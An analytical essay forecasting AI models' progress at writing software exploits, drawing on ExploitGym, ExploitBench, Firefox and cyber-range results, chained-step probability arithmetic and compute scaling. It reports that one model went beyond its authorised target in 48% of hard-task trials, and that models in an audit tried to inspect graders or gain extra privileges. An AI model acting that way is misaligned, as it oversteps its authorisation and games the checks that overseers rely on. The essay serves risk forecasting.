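Better crash reproduction accounts for a factor of 1.12 in this tenfold improvement, and better exploitation for a factor of 8.9. By early 2026, triggering the bug was no longer what limited models, since even a perfect CyberGym score would raise Mythos Preview's chance of success only from 17% to about 21%. The two stages are probably related, because a bug that is hard to trigger may also be hard to exploit, but that would not change these results much.

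A year earlier, the best models reproduced only about 12% of CyberGym's crashes. Most attempts to write an exploit from a description would then have failed at the first stage, reproducing the crash, so progress on CyberGym was progress on a real obstacle. CyberGym scores therefore became much less informative about exploit writing as they rose.

Epoch AI's combined index of hacking ability shows the same split. It puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI attributes much of that lead to large jumps on ExploitGym, its browser-only counterpart ExploitBench, AISI's cyber ranges and the smart-contract benchmark SCONE-bench. Cybench and CyberGym alone would have shown little sign of it.

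### Later scores from OpenAI and Anthropic

ExploitGym scores have continued to rise since May 2026, but the test conditions have changed several times. In June, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), an announcement of security tools, reported 25.95% for GPT-5.5 and 39.5% for the specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber, but did not state the time limit. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported only 15.1% for GPT-5.5, with a two-hour limit. It reported that the new GPT-5.6 Sol scored 24.9% in two hours and 33.7% in six.

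OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which introduced the model of that name, reported the next scores in September. It gave 42.4% for Astra and 30.3% for Sol, both without the six-hour limit, and included scores for three Claude models.

| Published | Model | Score | Time limit | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 13.4% | 2 hours | Wang and colleagues |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 25.95% | not given | OpenAI |
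| June 2026 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 39.5% | not given | OpenAI |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 15.1% | 2 hours | OpenAI |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9% | 2 hours | OpenAI |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.7% | 6 hours | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | none | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | none | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 28.4% | not given | OpenAI |
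| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 30.4% | not given | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | not given | OpenAI |

GPT-5.5 alone has three scores, from 13.4% to 25.95%. The odds of success at the top of that range are 2.3 times those at the bottom, almost as large a difference as between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. A longer time limit in June might explain the difference. OpenAI may also have counted exploits of unintended flaws, which would have given GPT-5.5 a score of 23.4% in the original test. The cause is unclear from the June announcement.

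The smaller difference between 13.4% and 15.1% may come from hardware speed. A model can do more work within a time limit if it responds faster, and OpenAI ran its July tests on an internal service that was faster than the public one.

Sol's 33.7% and Astra's 42.4% don't belong in the same series either, because Sol's result is from July, with a six-hour limit, and Astra's is from September, without one. OpenAI writes that removing the limit had little effect because both models are fast enough. But Sol's score fell from 33.7% to 30.3% without the limit, which should have made the test easier, so either something else changed or chance played a part.

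A change in the test may explain Sol's lower score. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) mentions in a footnote that by August OpenAI had moved ExploitGym to a new implementation with isolated environments and strict monitoring for misbehaviour. Stricter isolation could lower a model's score if it had been taking shortcuts. Sol was capable of that. In a separate test with difficult or impossible tasks, it went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra never did. However, OpenAI doesn't connect this with Sol's lower score.

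The fair comparison is between Astra's 42.4% and Sol's 30.3%, which OpenAI reported together. The gain is 0.53 in log-odds. Using Sol's July figure instead would make the gain look almost a third smaller, at 0.37.

The test conditions are less clear for the Claude models. OpenAI labels two of the scores Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the names of the public models, but a footnote explains that they come from the Mythos versions, which have fewer safeguards. The footnote doesn't say who ran the tests or for how long. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model substantially outperformed Opus 5 on ExploitGym, which matches the order in OpenAI's results. We can't tell how much of Astra's 12-point lead over Mythos 5.1 would remain under equal conditions.

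### How fast the odds of an exploit grew

The GPT models allow a rough estimate of the growth rate if we compare only scores that one tester obtained under one set of conditions, and then link the steps:

- GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, two hours, tested by Wang and colleagues: from 6.0% to 13.4%, a 2.4-fold rise in odds
- GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, two hours, tested by OpenAI: from 15.1% to 24.9%, a 1.9-fold rise
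- GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, no time limit, tested by OpenAI: from 30.3% to 42.4%, a 1.7-fold rise

Overall, the odds of exploit success rose 7.6-fold between March and September 2026, almost three doublings in about six months. AISI's trend in time horizons, combined with the usual logistic curve, implies that the odds double only every 4.7 months. The odds grew more than twice as fast as this trend implies, even though it came from tests of hacking ability and was itself faster than most.

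This estimate relies on a few models from one company, and much of the growth came in the seven weeks between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. From GPT-5.5 onwards, the odds doubled about every three months. Linking the steps also assumes that changing the time limit or implementation multiplies every model's odds by the same factor. The six-hour runs of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview suggest that it doesn't.

Some of the rise may also come from the models' familiarity with the bugs. Wang and colleagues considered this risk limited, because most of the vulnerabilities have no complete public exploit and their judge rejects copies of known exploits. But the bugs are old and well documented. OpenAI acknowledged the concern when it released Astra, and also tested the model on newer vulnerabilities.

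### Whether a fixed conversion works

CyberGym could still be useful for forecasting if its gains understated exploit progress by a constant factor. From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, each gain of one log-odds unit on CyberGym corresponded to a gain of 4.6 units on ExploitGym. Two later pairs of OpenAI models provide a test of whether that factor is constant.

OpenAI's announcements also include scores for SEC-bench Pro, in which models must find flaws in complex software and write inputs that demonstrate them. This task is closer to CyberGym's than to ExploitGym's, but the scores still had room to rise. The table shows gains in log-odds between two scores on the same benchmark, reported under matching conditions or side by side, except for Sol's CyberGym score of 84.5%, which comes from TrendAI's selection of leaderboard results.

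| From | To | CyberGym | SEC-bench Pro | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | 0.55 | – | 2.52 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.19 | 1.07 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | – | 0.44 | 0.53 |

The factor of 4.6 is too high for the OpenAI models. It gives 56% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, which scored 39.5% (an actual factor of 2.2), and 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 24.9% (a factor of 3.2). CyberGym understated the gain each time, but nobody could have known in advance by how much. The factor is also very sensitive to error near the top of the benchmark. If Sol had solved 1% more of CyberGym's tasks, its factor would have been 2.3 instead of 3.2.

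Saturation is only part of the problem, because two models can make the same progress in exploitation but very different progress in finding and triggering bugs. GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol both improved on GPT-5.5 by 0.62 on ExploitGym, but Sol gained more than three times as much as GPT-5.5-Cyber on SEC-bench Pro.

Training probably explains some of this. OpenAI built GPT-5.5-Cyber for security work and trained it to refuse less, so it may have gained on exploits partly by attempting tasks that GPT-5.5 declined. Sol is a general model that improved at many things. If developers can train for one stage more than another, a conversion factor from past models reflects how those models were trained and may change with the next model.

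CyberGym does somewhat better at ranking models. Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview come in the same order on both benchmarks. But GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview are barely a point apart on CyberGym, so a slightly different test could have reversed them.

### Bugs that cannot be exploited

ExploitGym includes bugs for which an exploit may not exist, whereas every bug in CyberGym has at least one input known to trigger it. Wang and colleagues did not have a working exploit for every ExploitGym task and did not remove the unexploitable ones. In private correspondence with Epoch AI, they estimated that 60–70% of the bugs allow code execution with the mitigations off. The maximum score would then be between 539 and 629 of the 898 bugs. It must be lower with the mitigations on, but there is no published estimate.

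Models had exploited 239 of the bugs by May, so at least 27% are exploitable, and GPT-6 Astra's score raises this minimum to 42%. Nobody has shown that a model or a person can exploit the rest of the 60–70%.

This hidden maximum hardly affects the comparison between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. If we assume that 65% of the bugs are exploitable and count only those, the gain in log-odds rises from 2.5 to 2.6. Epoch AI used the same 65% when it built its index in June and found that any maximum of 50% or more gave similar results.

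How much Astra can still improve on the benchmark depends heavily on the maximum achievable score. Its score of 42.4% means it exploited 61% of the exploitable bugs if the maximum is 70%, or 71% if it is 60%. If the maximum were 50%, the share would be 85%.

The maximum also changes the measured trend. From GPT-5.5 to Astra, the odds of success doubled about every three months over all 898 bugs, but every two months or slightly more over the exploitable bugs alone, again assuming that 65% of them are exploitable. Part of the apparent slowdown since April may therefore come from counting bugs that no model could have exploited.

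A forecast that ignores the maximum possible score soon becomes too high. If the odds of success kept doubling every two months from Astra's score of 42.4%, the score would reach 85% after six months, well above what Wang and colleagues think possible. Applying the same growth only to the exploitable bugs gives 61%.

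## Why exploit success can jump after staying near zero

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned Firefox bugs into working exploits in at most about 1% of attempts. A month later, Claude Mythos Preview did so in about 70%. No published doubling time implied an increase close to this large. But a jump in exploit success doesn't require an equally large jump in ability, because an exploit is a series of steps and usually fails if any step fails.

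### Ten steps in a row

Suppose an exploit needs ten steps, and a model completes each one with probability p, regardless of how the other steps went. The chance of completing the whole exploit is then

success rate = p^10

When p rises from 0.70 to 0.95, the success rate on the whole task rises from 2.8% to 60%. An increase of about a third in the chance of success at each step therefore makes the model about 21 times as likely to complete the whole task.

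The table shows what happens if a model's error rate at each step keeps halving.

| Chance of failing at each step | Chance of completing all ten | Rise in odds from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.6% | – |
| 20% | 11% | 20-fold |
| 10% | 35% | 4.5-fold |
| 5% | 60% | 2.8-fold |
| 2.5% | 78% | 2.3-fold |

While the error rate is above 40%, a test with a hundred attempts would usually record no successes. After the error rate halves twice, the model succeeds a third of the time. The last column shows why this jump is hard to forecast. On the usual logistic curve, the odds of success double each time the horizon doubles. In a chain of steps, the odds rise much faster than that while success is rare, so a logistic forecast that starts from a success rate of 0.6% will be far too low. The chain model is the half-life curve with steps in place of hours, and it has the same weakness of assuming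 that every step is equally risky.

The formula also assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. But some bugs are easier than others, so a model that does well on one step of an exploit will often do well on the next. If the model's chance per step is 0.95 on half of the bugs and 0.45 on the other half, the average is still 0.70, but the model completes 30% of the exploits instead of 2.8%. When bugs vary this much, successes appear earlier and the average success rate rises more gradually, because the model becomes able to exploit different bugs at different times.

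Recovery from errors changes the result even more. If a model with p = 0.70 gets a second try at every step it fails, its chance per step rises to 0.91 and its chance of finishing rises from 3% to 39%. With a third try, it finishes 76% of the time. A model could therefore improve this much by noticing its failures and trying again, without getting better at individual attempts. This works only if the model can tell when a step has failed and the second try doesn't fail for the same reason as the first.

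In a test environment, the model can restart a crashed program and try again as often as needed. An attacker can do the same on a private copy, but may get only one chance against the real target. Cheng and colleagues therefore stress the value of reliable exploits. They describe one V8 bug for which the publicly known exploits depended on luck, while Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time.

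### Where models stop on ExploitBench

Most exploit tests record only whether the whole chain worked. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures the stages separately, using 41 known vulnerabilities in the V8 JavaScript engine with all of its usual mitigations on. The model receives the source code, a description of the bug and the patch that fixed it. It has 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one tool call, and gets three trials per bug.

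An automated checker tests for 16 capabilities, which Lee and Brumley group into five tiers. At the lowest tier, the model only has to run the code that the patch changed. The higher tiers require it, in order, to trigger the bug, gain some control over memory inside V8's sandbox, extend that control beyond the sandbox, and take over the program to run its own code. A capability counts only if it works in three rounds with different memory layouts. 429 submissions failed this test because they relied on a fixed memory address.

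The table shows the number of bugs on which at least one of the three trials reached each stage.

| Model | Ran the patched code | Triggered the bug | Control inside the sandbox | Control beyond the sandbox | Code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
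| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every model triggered at least some of the bugs, but the sandbox stopped almost all of them. Together, the eight publicly released models gained control inside the sandbox 54 times and escaped it only twice, both times with GPT-5.5.

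These counts make it possible to check the arithmetic of chained steps on real exploits, by comparing GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview stage by stage:

- Triggering the bug: 66% of all bugs for GPT-5.5 and 90% for Mythos Preview, a factor of 1.4
- Going from there to control inside the sandbox: 48% and 95%, a factor of 2.0
- Going from there to control beyond the sandbox: 15% and 60%, a factor of 3.9

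Mythos Preview was at most about four times as good as GPT-5.5 at any one stage, yet it got beyond the sandbox on more than ten times as many bugs (21 against 2). The tenfold figure is very rough because GPT-5.5 succeeded on only two bugs.

Mythos Preview gained control inside the sandbox on 35 bugs but got beyond it on only 21 of them, so the sandbox was still an obstacle for the strongest model. Lee and Brumley write that it almost always got out once it had control inside, but that is true only of those 21 bugs.

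Cheng and colleagues report a higher figure for Mythos Preview, with code execution on 21 of the 41 bugs, because they include a second version of the test in which the harness prompts models to keep going or to wrap up. Mythos Preview succeeded on 16 bugs in that version, including three it had missed in the main one. The 21 bugs are those it exploited at least once in six trials. GPT-5.5 achieved code execution on one bug, but only when Lee and Brumley ran it in OpenAI's own coding harness.

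The chance of success in a single trial is lower. In the main version, Mythos Preview gained control beyond the sandbox in 41 of 123 trials, so it probably achieved code execution in no more than a third of them. By September, Claude Mythos 5.1 wrote full exploits in 222 of 410 trials (54%) across both versions, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. The odds of success had more than doubled in about five months, so scores kept rising after the jump, at least as fast as AISI's 4.7-month doubling time would imply.

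### The Firefox exploit test

Anthropic has run its Firefox test on more generations of models, so it shows the jump more clearly. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe the original version in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*. They gave Opus 4.6 the Firefox bugs it had found and asked it to write exploits. To succeed, it had to read and write a file on the target machine. Several hundred runs, costing about $4,000 in total, produced two exploits, both of which worked only in a test environment without the browser's sandbox.

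Anthropic then turned this into a fixed benchmark, still without the sandbox. A model receives 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 found in Firefox 147 and makes five attempts from each, for 250 in total. The model scores 0.5 for gaining partial control of the processor and 1 for a full exploit that copies a secret file.

| Model | Reported | Full exploits | Success rate | At least partial control |
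|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 2 of several hundred | about 1% or less | not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview | June 2026 | 177 of 250 | 70.8% | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | 22 of 250 | 8.8% | not given |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 221 of 250 | 88.4% | 90.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 131 of 250 | 52.4% | 87.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 245 of 250 | 98.0% | not given |

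The figures for Mythos Preview differ slightly between reports. Carlini and colleagues counted 181 full exploits in April, plus 29 attempts that gained partial control. The table uses the rate that Anthropic published in June, when it ran Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 in the same harness.

If Opus 4.6 also made about 250 attempts, the odds of success rose 300-fold between that model and Mythos Preview, a gain of 5.7 in log-odds. The two models came out about two months apart, but the same gain would have taken more than three years under AISI's trend and the usual logistic curve.

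The design of the test probably exaggerates the jump. A model has to survey the crashes, work out which are useful and pick one to develop into an exploit. The starting points differ, but the description doesn't rule out a model choosing the same easily exploitable bug each time. Once a model can exploit such a bug, it could succeed from most of the starting points. A success rate of 98% therefore doesn't show that 98% of the crash groups contain an exploitable bug. On ExploitGym, where the exploit has to use the given bug, the gain between the same two models was only 2.5 in log-odds.

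Among the Opus models alone, the success rate rose less suddenly, from roughly 1% with Opus 4.6 to 8.8% with Opus 4.8 and 52.4% with Opus 5. If Opus 4.6 made 250 attempts, each step is a gain of about 2.5 in log-odds. This is still very fast, but it would have been easier to extrapolate. Much of the jump in April came from Anthropic adding a new class of model above Opus, and a trend fitted to earlier releases can't predict when a developer will do that.

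Another of Anthropic's internal tests shows no comparable jump so far. The model gets an entry point into fully patched open-source software and must find a new flaw by itself, then gain as much control as it can. Out of roughly 830 entry points, Mythos Preview took control of the program's execution on 12, Mythos 5 on 13 and Mythos 5.1 on 17, while Opus 4.8 never did. The model that succeeds in 98% of attempts at Firefox succeeds on only about 2% of these targets. We don't know how many of the targets contain an exploitable flaw, so 2% could be near the maximum or far below it.

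### How much of the jump comes from scoring

AI researchers have argued for years about whether language models acquire abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks on which small models scored near chance and larger ones did much better, and called such abilities emergent. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

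Their explanation uses the same arithmetic as the ten-step exploit. If an answer counts only when every digit is right, the score stays near zero until the model gets each digit right almost every time. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic answers by how many symbols were wrong, scores improved smoothly with model size. They also found that more than 92% of the reported jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two scoring rules. One requires the exact answer, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the correct option highest.

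Small tests can also make a low success rate look like zero. Anthropic had to pay for several hundred attempts to see that Opus 4.6 could exploit Firefox bugs at all.

ExploitBench supports their argument in part. When scored only by code execution, all eight released models get zero in the main test, so GPT-5.5 scores the same as Haiku 4.5. But the models gained control inside the sandbox on anywhere from 0 to 16 bugs, so partial credit shows which ones were getting closer. Cheng and colleagues found that only models since Opus 4.6 made any progress at this stage. A forecaster with these results in February 2026 would have known that the sandbox was the main remaining obstacle, but Lee and Brumley didn't publish the benchmark until May, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

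Partial scores also jumped. Mythos Preview demonstrated an average of 9.9 of the 16 capabilities per trial, compared with 4.4 for GPT-5.5. If all-or-nothing scoring fully explained the jump in exploit success, partial scores should have risen much more smoothly. The comparison is imperfect, though, because each of the 16 capabilities is itself pass or fail and the models come from different developers.

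On Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, which gives partial credit on ExploitBench, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. Measured by full exploits in Firefox, the model made more than three years' progress at once. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different tests and different trends, but the gap is so large that all-or-nothing scoring probably explains much of the apparent jump. The remaining seven months look like a real gain in ability.

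Partial credit still doesn't reliably predict when full exploits will arrive. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained control inside the sandbox on more bugs than any other released model, but never escaped it. When the harness prompted GPT-5.5 to keep going, it gained control inside the sandbox on 22 bugs instead of 13, but beyond the sandbox on 1 instead of 2. Partial scores can also approach their maximum while full-exploit rates still differ. In the Firefox test, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 gained at least partial control about equally often (87% and 90%), but Mythos 5 wrote full exploits far more often (88% against 52%).

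An attacker gains little from an exploit that stops inside the sandbox, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters for risk. Even if ability at each step improves smoothly and predictably, a forecaster still has to convert it into a success rate for the whole chain, and small errors in the per-step estimate compound. With ten steps, an estimate of 0.80 per step gives a success rate of 11%, but the rate is 6% if the true figure is 0.75 and 20% if it is 0.85. With 20 steps, 0.80 per step gives only 1%.

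### Training on exploits that a program can check

Reinforcement learning could also speed up progress. A model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a program can judge each attempt reliably and with little compute. Exploits are well suited to it because they either give the attacker control or they don't. Lee and Brumley designed their checks with this use in mind. For a given random seed, the same submission always gets the same score, whereas an AI judge may score it inconsistently, which adds noise to the training.

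This kind of training could produce a jump. A model that completes one exploit in a thousand attempts gives the training process only one success to learn from, while a 3% success rate would give it about 30. Partial credit would help even earlier, by rewarding a model that gets closer without finishing. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber scored well above GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym, which is some evidence that specialised training helps, although part of its lead may come from refusing fewer tasks.

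The best objection is that existing trends already include training of this kind. Many of the models AISI used to estimate its 4.7-month doubling time are reasoning models, which developers train largely on problems with checkable answers. To beat that trend, developers would have to expand such training faster than they have so far, or make it more effective. The largest jump to date, by Mythos Preview, doesn't clearly support the argument either. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to write exploits, and that the ability followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Training on checkable programming tasks may have contributed to those improvements, but any forecast based on past models already includes such benefits of general training.

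Training models to write exploits also has practical limits. An ExploitBench trial with Mythos Preview cost about $204 on average, so ten thousand training attempts at that price would cost about $2 million. Models may also cheat. Lee and Brumley's audit of 615 trials found 19 cases in which a model tried to inspect the grading program or gain extra privileges. Safeguards blocked all 19, but a model trained against a weaker checker could learn to bypass it instead of writing exploits.

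### AI that speeds up AI research

Progress may also accelerate because AI models now help build their successors. If this made research 50% faster, and research speed translated directly into capability, a doubling time of 4.7 months would shrink to 3.1 months. Horizons would then grow 14-fold in a year instead of 6-fold.

There is some evidence that models are getting better at the work involved. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up the training of a small language model. When Anthropic repeated the test on identical hardware in June 2026, Opus 4.6 achieved an average speed-up of 31 times, Mythos Preview 61 times and Mythos 5 70 times.

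But faster coding doesn't speed up research as a whole by the same amount. Anthropic wrote in June that AI assistance was meaningfully speeding up its work but was well short of doubling its overall pace of progress. The gains were mostly in engineering, with less effect on research judgment. In September, it again reported no dramatic acceleration that it could attribute to AI. Anthropic keeps many of the underlying figures private for competitive reasons, so outsiders can't fully check this assessment. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5 on 38 difficult software tasks, and the results were consistent with progress roughly on trend. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved, and METR could not set an upper limit on its ability.

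Anthropic's index of general ability gives a more direct test of whether progress is compounding. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 were above the old trend line by about the same amount. If Mythos Preview had started a cycle in which each model speeds up work on the next, Mythos 5 should have been even further above the line. Anthropic concludes that the trend moved up once and then continued at its earlier slope. Under that reading, a forecaster should raise the starting point after Mythos Preview but keep the old doubling time. However, the index measures general ability, and one later model isn't enough to establish the slope for exploit writing.

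## How the computing spent per attempt changes the result

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the token budget, time limit and number of attempts. When Lyptus Research gave GPT-5.3 Codex five times as many tokens, its time horizon more than tripled. ExploitGym's six-hour runs also produced exploits that its two-hour runs did not. Attackers set their own limits, so a forecast based on a tester's limits can be far too low for an attacker who uses more computing.

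DeepSeek v4 Flash, an inexpensive Chinese model, scored 76.1% on Cybench when Kassianik and colleagues counted only successes that had cost $0.80 or less, and 86.4% with the full limit of $2.10. The higher limit doubled the odds of success, which on the usual logistic curve equals 4.7 months of progress at AISI's pace. Spending averaged $1.03 per solved task under the lower limit, but about $4.60 for each additional task solved under the higher one.

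### Longer attempts on cyber ranges

The AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two cyber ranges. One is "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a company network, and the other is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The researchers varied the token budget and counted the steps each model completed.

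Each tenfold increase in the token budget added about the same number of steps. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and progress had not levelled off at 100 million. The person running the model needs no special skill to get this improvement.

Newer models also did better with the same number of tokens. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps of the company attack, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. That is a gain of 8.1 steps in 18 months, or 0.45 a month. If the 59% improvement applied to Opus 4.6, ten times as many tokens would add another 5.8 steps, which equals about 13 months of progress at 10 million tokens. A run with 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, according to AISI.

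The steps are not equally hard, however. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, which would take an expert only about 6 of the 14 hours that AISI then estimated for the whole attack. (It has since raised the estimate to roughly 20 hours.) By the earlier estimate, the remaining ten steps would take an expert 48 minutes each on average, compared with 16 minutes for the 22. Completing six more steps near the end is therefore a much larger achievement than completing six near the beginning.

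On the industrial range, even the newest of the seven models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past the third. A few months later, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole range in 3 of 10 attempts. Nobody could have predicted this by extending the February models' token curves, because the improvement came from a new model.

Some models stop improving as they use more tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested five models on The Last Ones with up to 100 million tokens. Three were still improving at 100 million. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, and Mythos Preview levelled off at a high but not perfect average. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, although the threshold for counting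 as improvement was low (at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens).

More tokens help less in some other fields. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, raising the token budget from 16 million to 30 million improved the score by only 0.3 percentage points. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra computing helps most when a model can use it to search, revise and check its own work. A model writing an exploit can do all three on a private copy of the program, so exploit writing is probably one of the tasks where extra computing helps most.

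### Larger budgets for ordinary hacking tests

The AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a joint study with Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities. Each organisation ran some of its private tasks with much higher limits than testers usually set: 50 million tokens per attempt at the Institute and 1,000 turns at Irregular. The models came out by the end of November 2025. When a model's record of its work grew too long, the harness condensed it so the model could continue.

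Older and newer models both improved with larger token budgets, but the newer ones made better use of them. About 8% of AISI's tasks needed between 10 and 50 million tokens, so a 10-million-token limit would have made them appear beyond the models' ability. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. This can't continue indefinitely, and while it does, each further gain takes twice as many additional tokens as the one before.

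Individual attempts were cheap. AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and always less than $60. At Irregular, the average attempt cost under $1 on easier tasks and up to $20 on most harder ones, with a few approaching $100. A reliable test is expensive because it needs many tasks and repeated attempts. AISI still had too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely, and it could not say how much of the gain came from the harness.

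Testers calculate time horizons from success rates, so a token budget that is too small also makes the horizon too short. AISI describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. On the logistic curve with b = 0.693, this difference equals three doublings of the horizon. Three doublings take 14 months at AISI's pace, so a forecaster who ignored the budget would be late by that much.

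Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. When the budget per attempt is very small, cost per success is high because hardly any attempt succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget at which it is lowest is the cheapest for getting a success from the model being tested.

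Some of the exploit tests also allow a rough estimate of the cost per success. Opus 4.6's two Firefox exploits cost about $2,000 each. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview's trials cost $204 each and at most a third achieved code execution, so each success cost at least $600. The difference doesn't show that the price fell, because the targets were different.

### Repeated attempts

Instead of making one attempt longer, an attacker can make more of them. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then for k attempts

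chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 13 attempts give a 12% chance of at least one success, 69 give 50%, and 100 give 63%. While the overall chance is small, it grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts, so a model that looks nearly useless in a single try can be dangerous when an attacker runs it many times.

But the formula assumes that the model has the same chance of success on every bug. Suppose instead that it has a 10% chance per attempt on one bug in ten and no chance on the other nine. The average success rate is still 1%, but more attempts soon stop helping because they can't raise the share of bugs exploited above 10%.

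| Attempts per bug | 1% chance on every bug | 10% chance on a tenth of bugs, none on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 13 | 12% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 10% |

A single-attempt benchmark can't distinguish these two cases, although in one, enough spending would eventually produce an exploit for every bug, and in the other, it would never produce exploits for more than a tenth of them. Some bugs must be impossible to exploit at any budget. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its bugs do not allow code execution even with the mitigations off.

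Actual success rates fall well short of the formula's predictions. When Anthropic had Sonnet 4.5 search for unknown vulnerabilities in open-source projects, it found one in 5% of projects with a single trial and in over 33% with 30 trials. If every project had offered the same 5% chance, 30 trials would have reached 79%. On CyberGym's known bugs, the same model went from 28.9% to 66.7%, where the formula predicts almost 100%. ExploitBench shows a smaller shortfall for exploits. Mythos Preview got beyond V8's sandbox in a third of its trials, so three independent trials per bug should have succeeded on 70% of the bugs, but they succeeded on 51%.

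Sonnet 4.5's search results could mean that about a third of the projects contained a flaw it had roughly a 15% chance of finding in each trial, and the rest contained none it could find. In that case, it would have found nearly all of the flaws within 30 trials, and another 30 would have added almost nothing. But the same two numbers would also fit if the chance varied from project to project, and then it would keep finding flaws with further trials. It would take more trials per project to show which explanation is closer to the truth.

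A fixed budget also forces a choice between a few long attempts and many short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones that split the same number of tokens. The ten short attempts raised the average success rate only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro, and from 66% to 72% on TerminalBench, a collection of command-line tasks. The newest models gained least, and Opus 4.6 did slightly worse on TerminalBench with ten attempts. The researchers did not repeat this comparison on hacking tasks, but long exploits, like the tasks in these benchmarks, probably need a certain depth of work in each attempt before more attempts help.

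More tokens can also go to refining a bad plan. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) found this with AI agents that try to improve other AI models by training them. On an easy set of school mathematics problems, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the remaining 11 million or so tokens added 2.1 points. On harder tasks, the agents mostly kept adjusting the strategy they had started with. A model could likewise fail at an exploit that needs an unusual approach, however often it tries.

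### Cheaper attempts

Falling prices let an attacker make more attempts for the same money. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, based on the cheapest model that reached each score at each date. For example, a 75% score on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025, but 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

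If this rate applied to exploits, the money that buys one attempt today would buy 13 in a year and 169 in two years. An attacker with a 1% chance of success per independent attempt would then have a 12% chance after one year and an 82% chance after two, even if the best models did not improve. In the first year the odds of success would rise about 14-fold, compared with 6-fold from AISI's 4.7-month doubling time on the usual logistic curve. If the bugs were like those in the right-hand column of the table, the chance of success would rise to 7.5% after one year and then level off at 10%.

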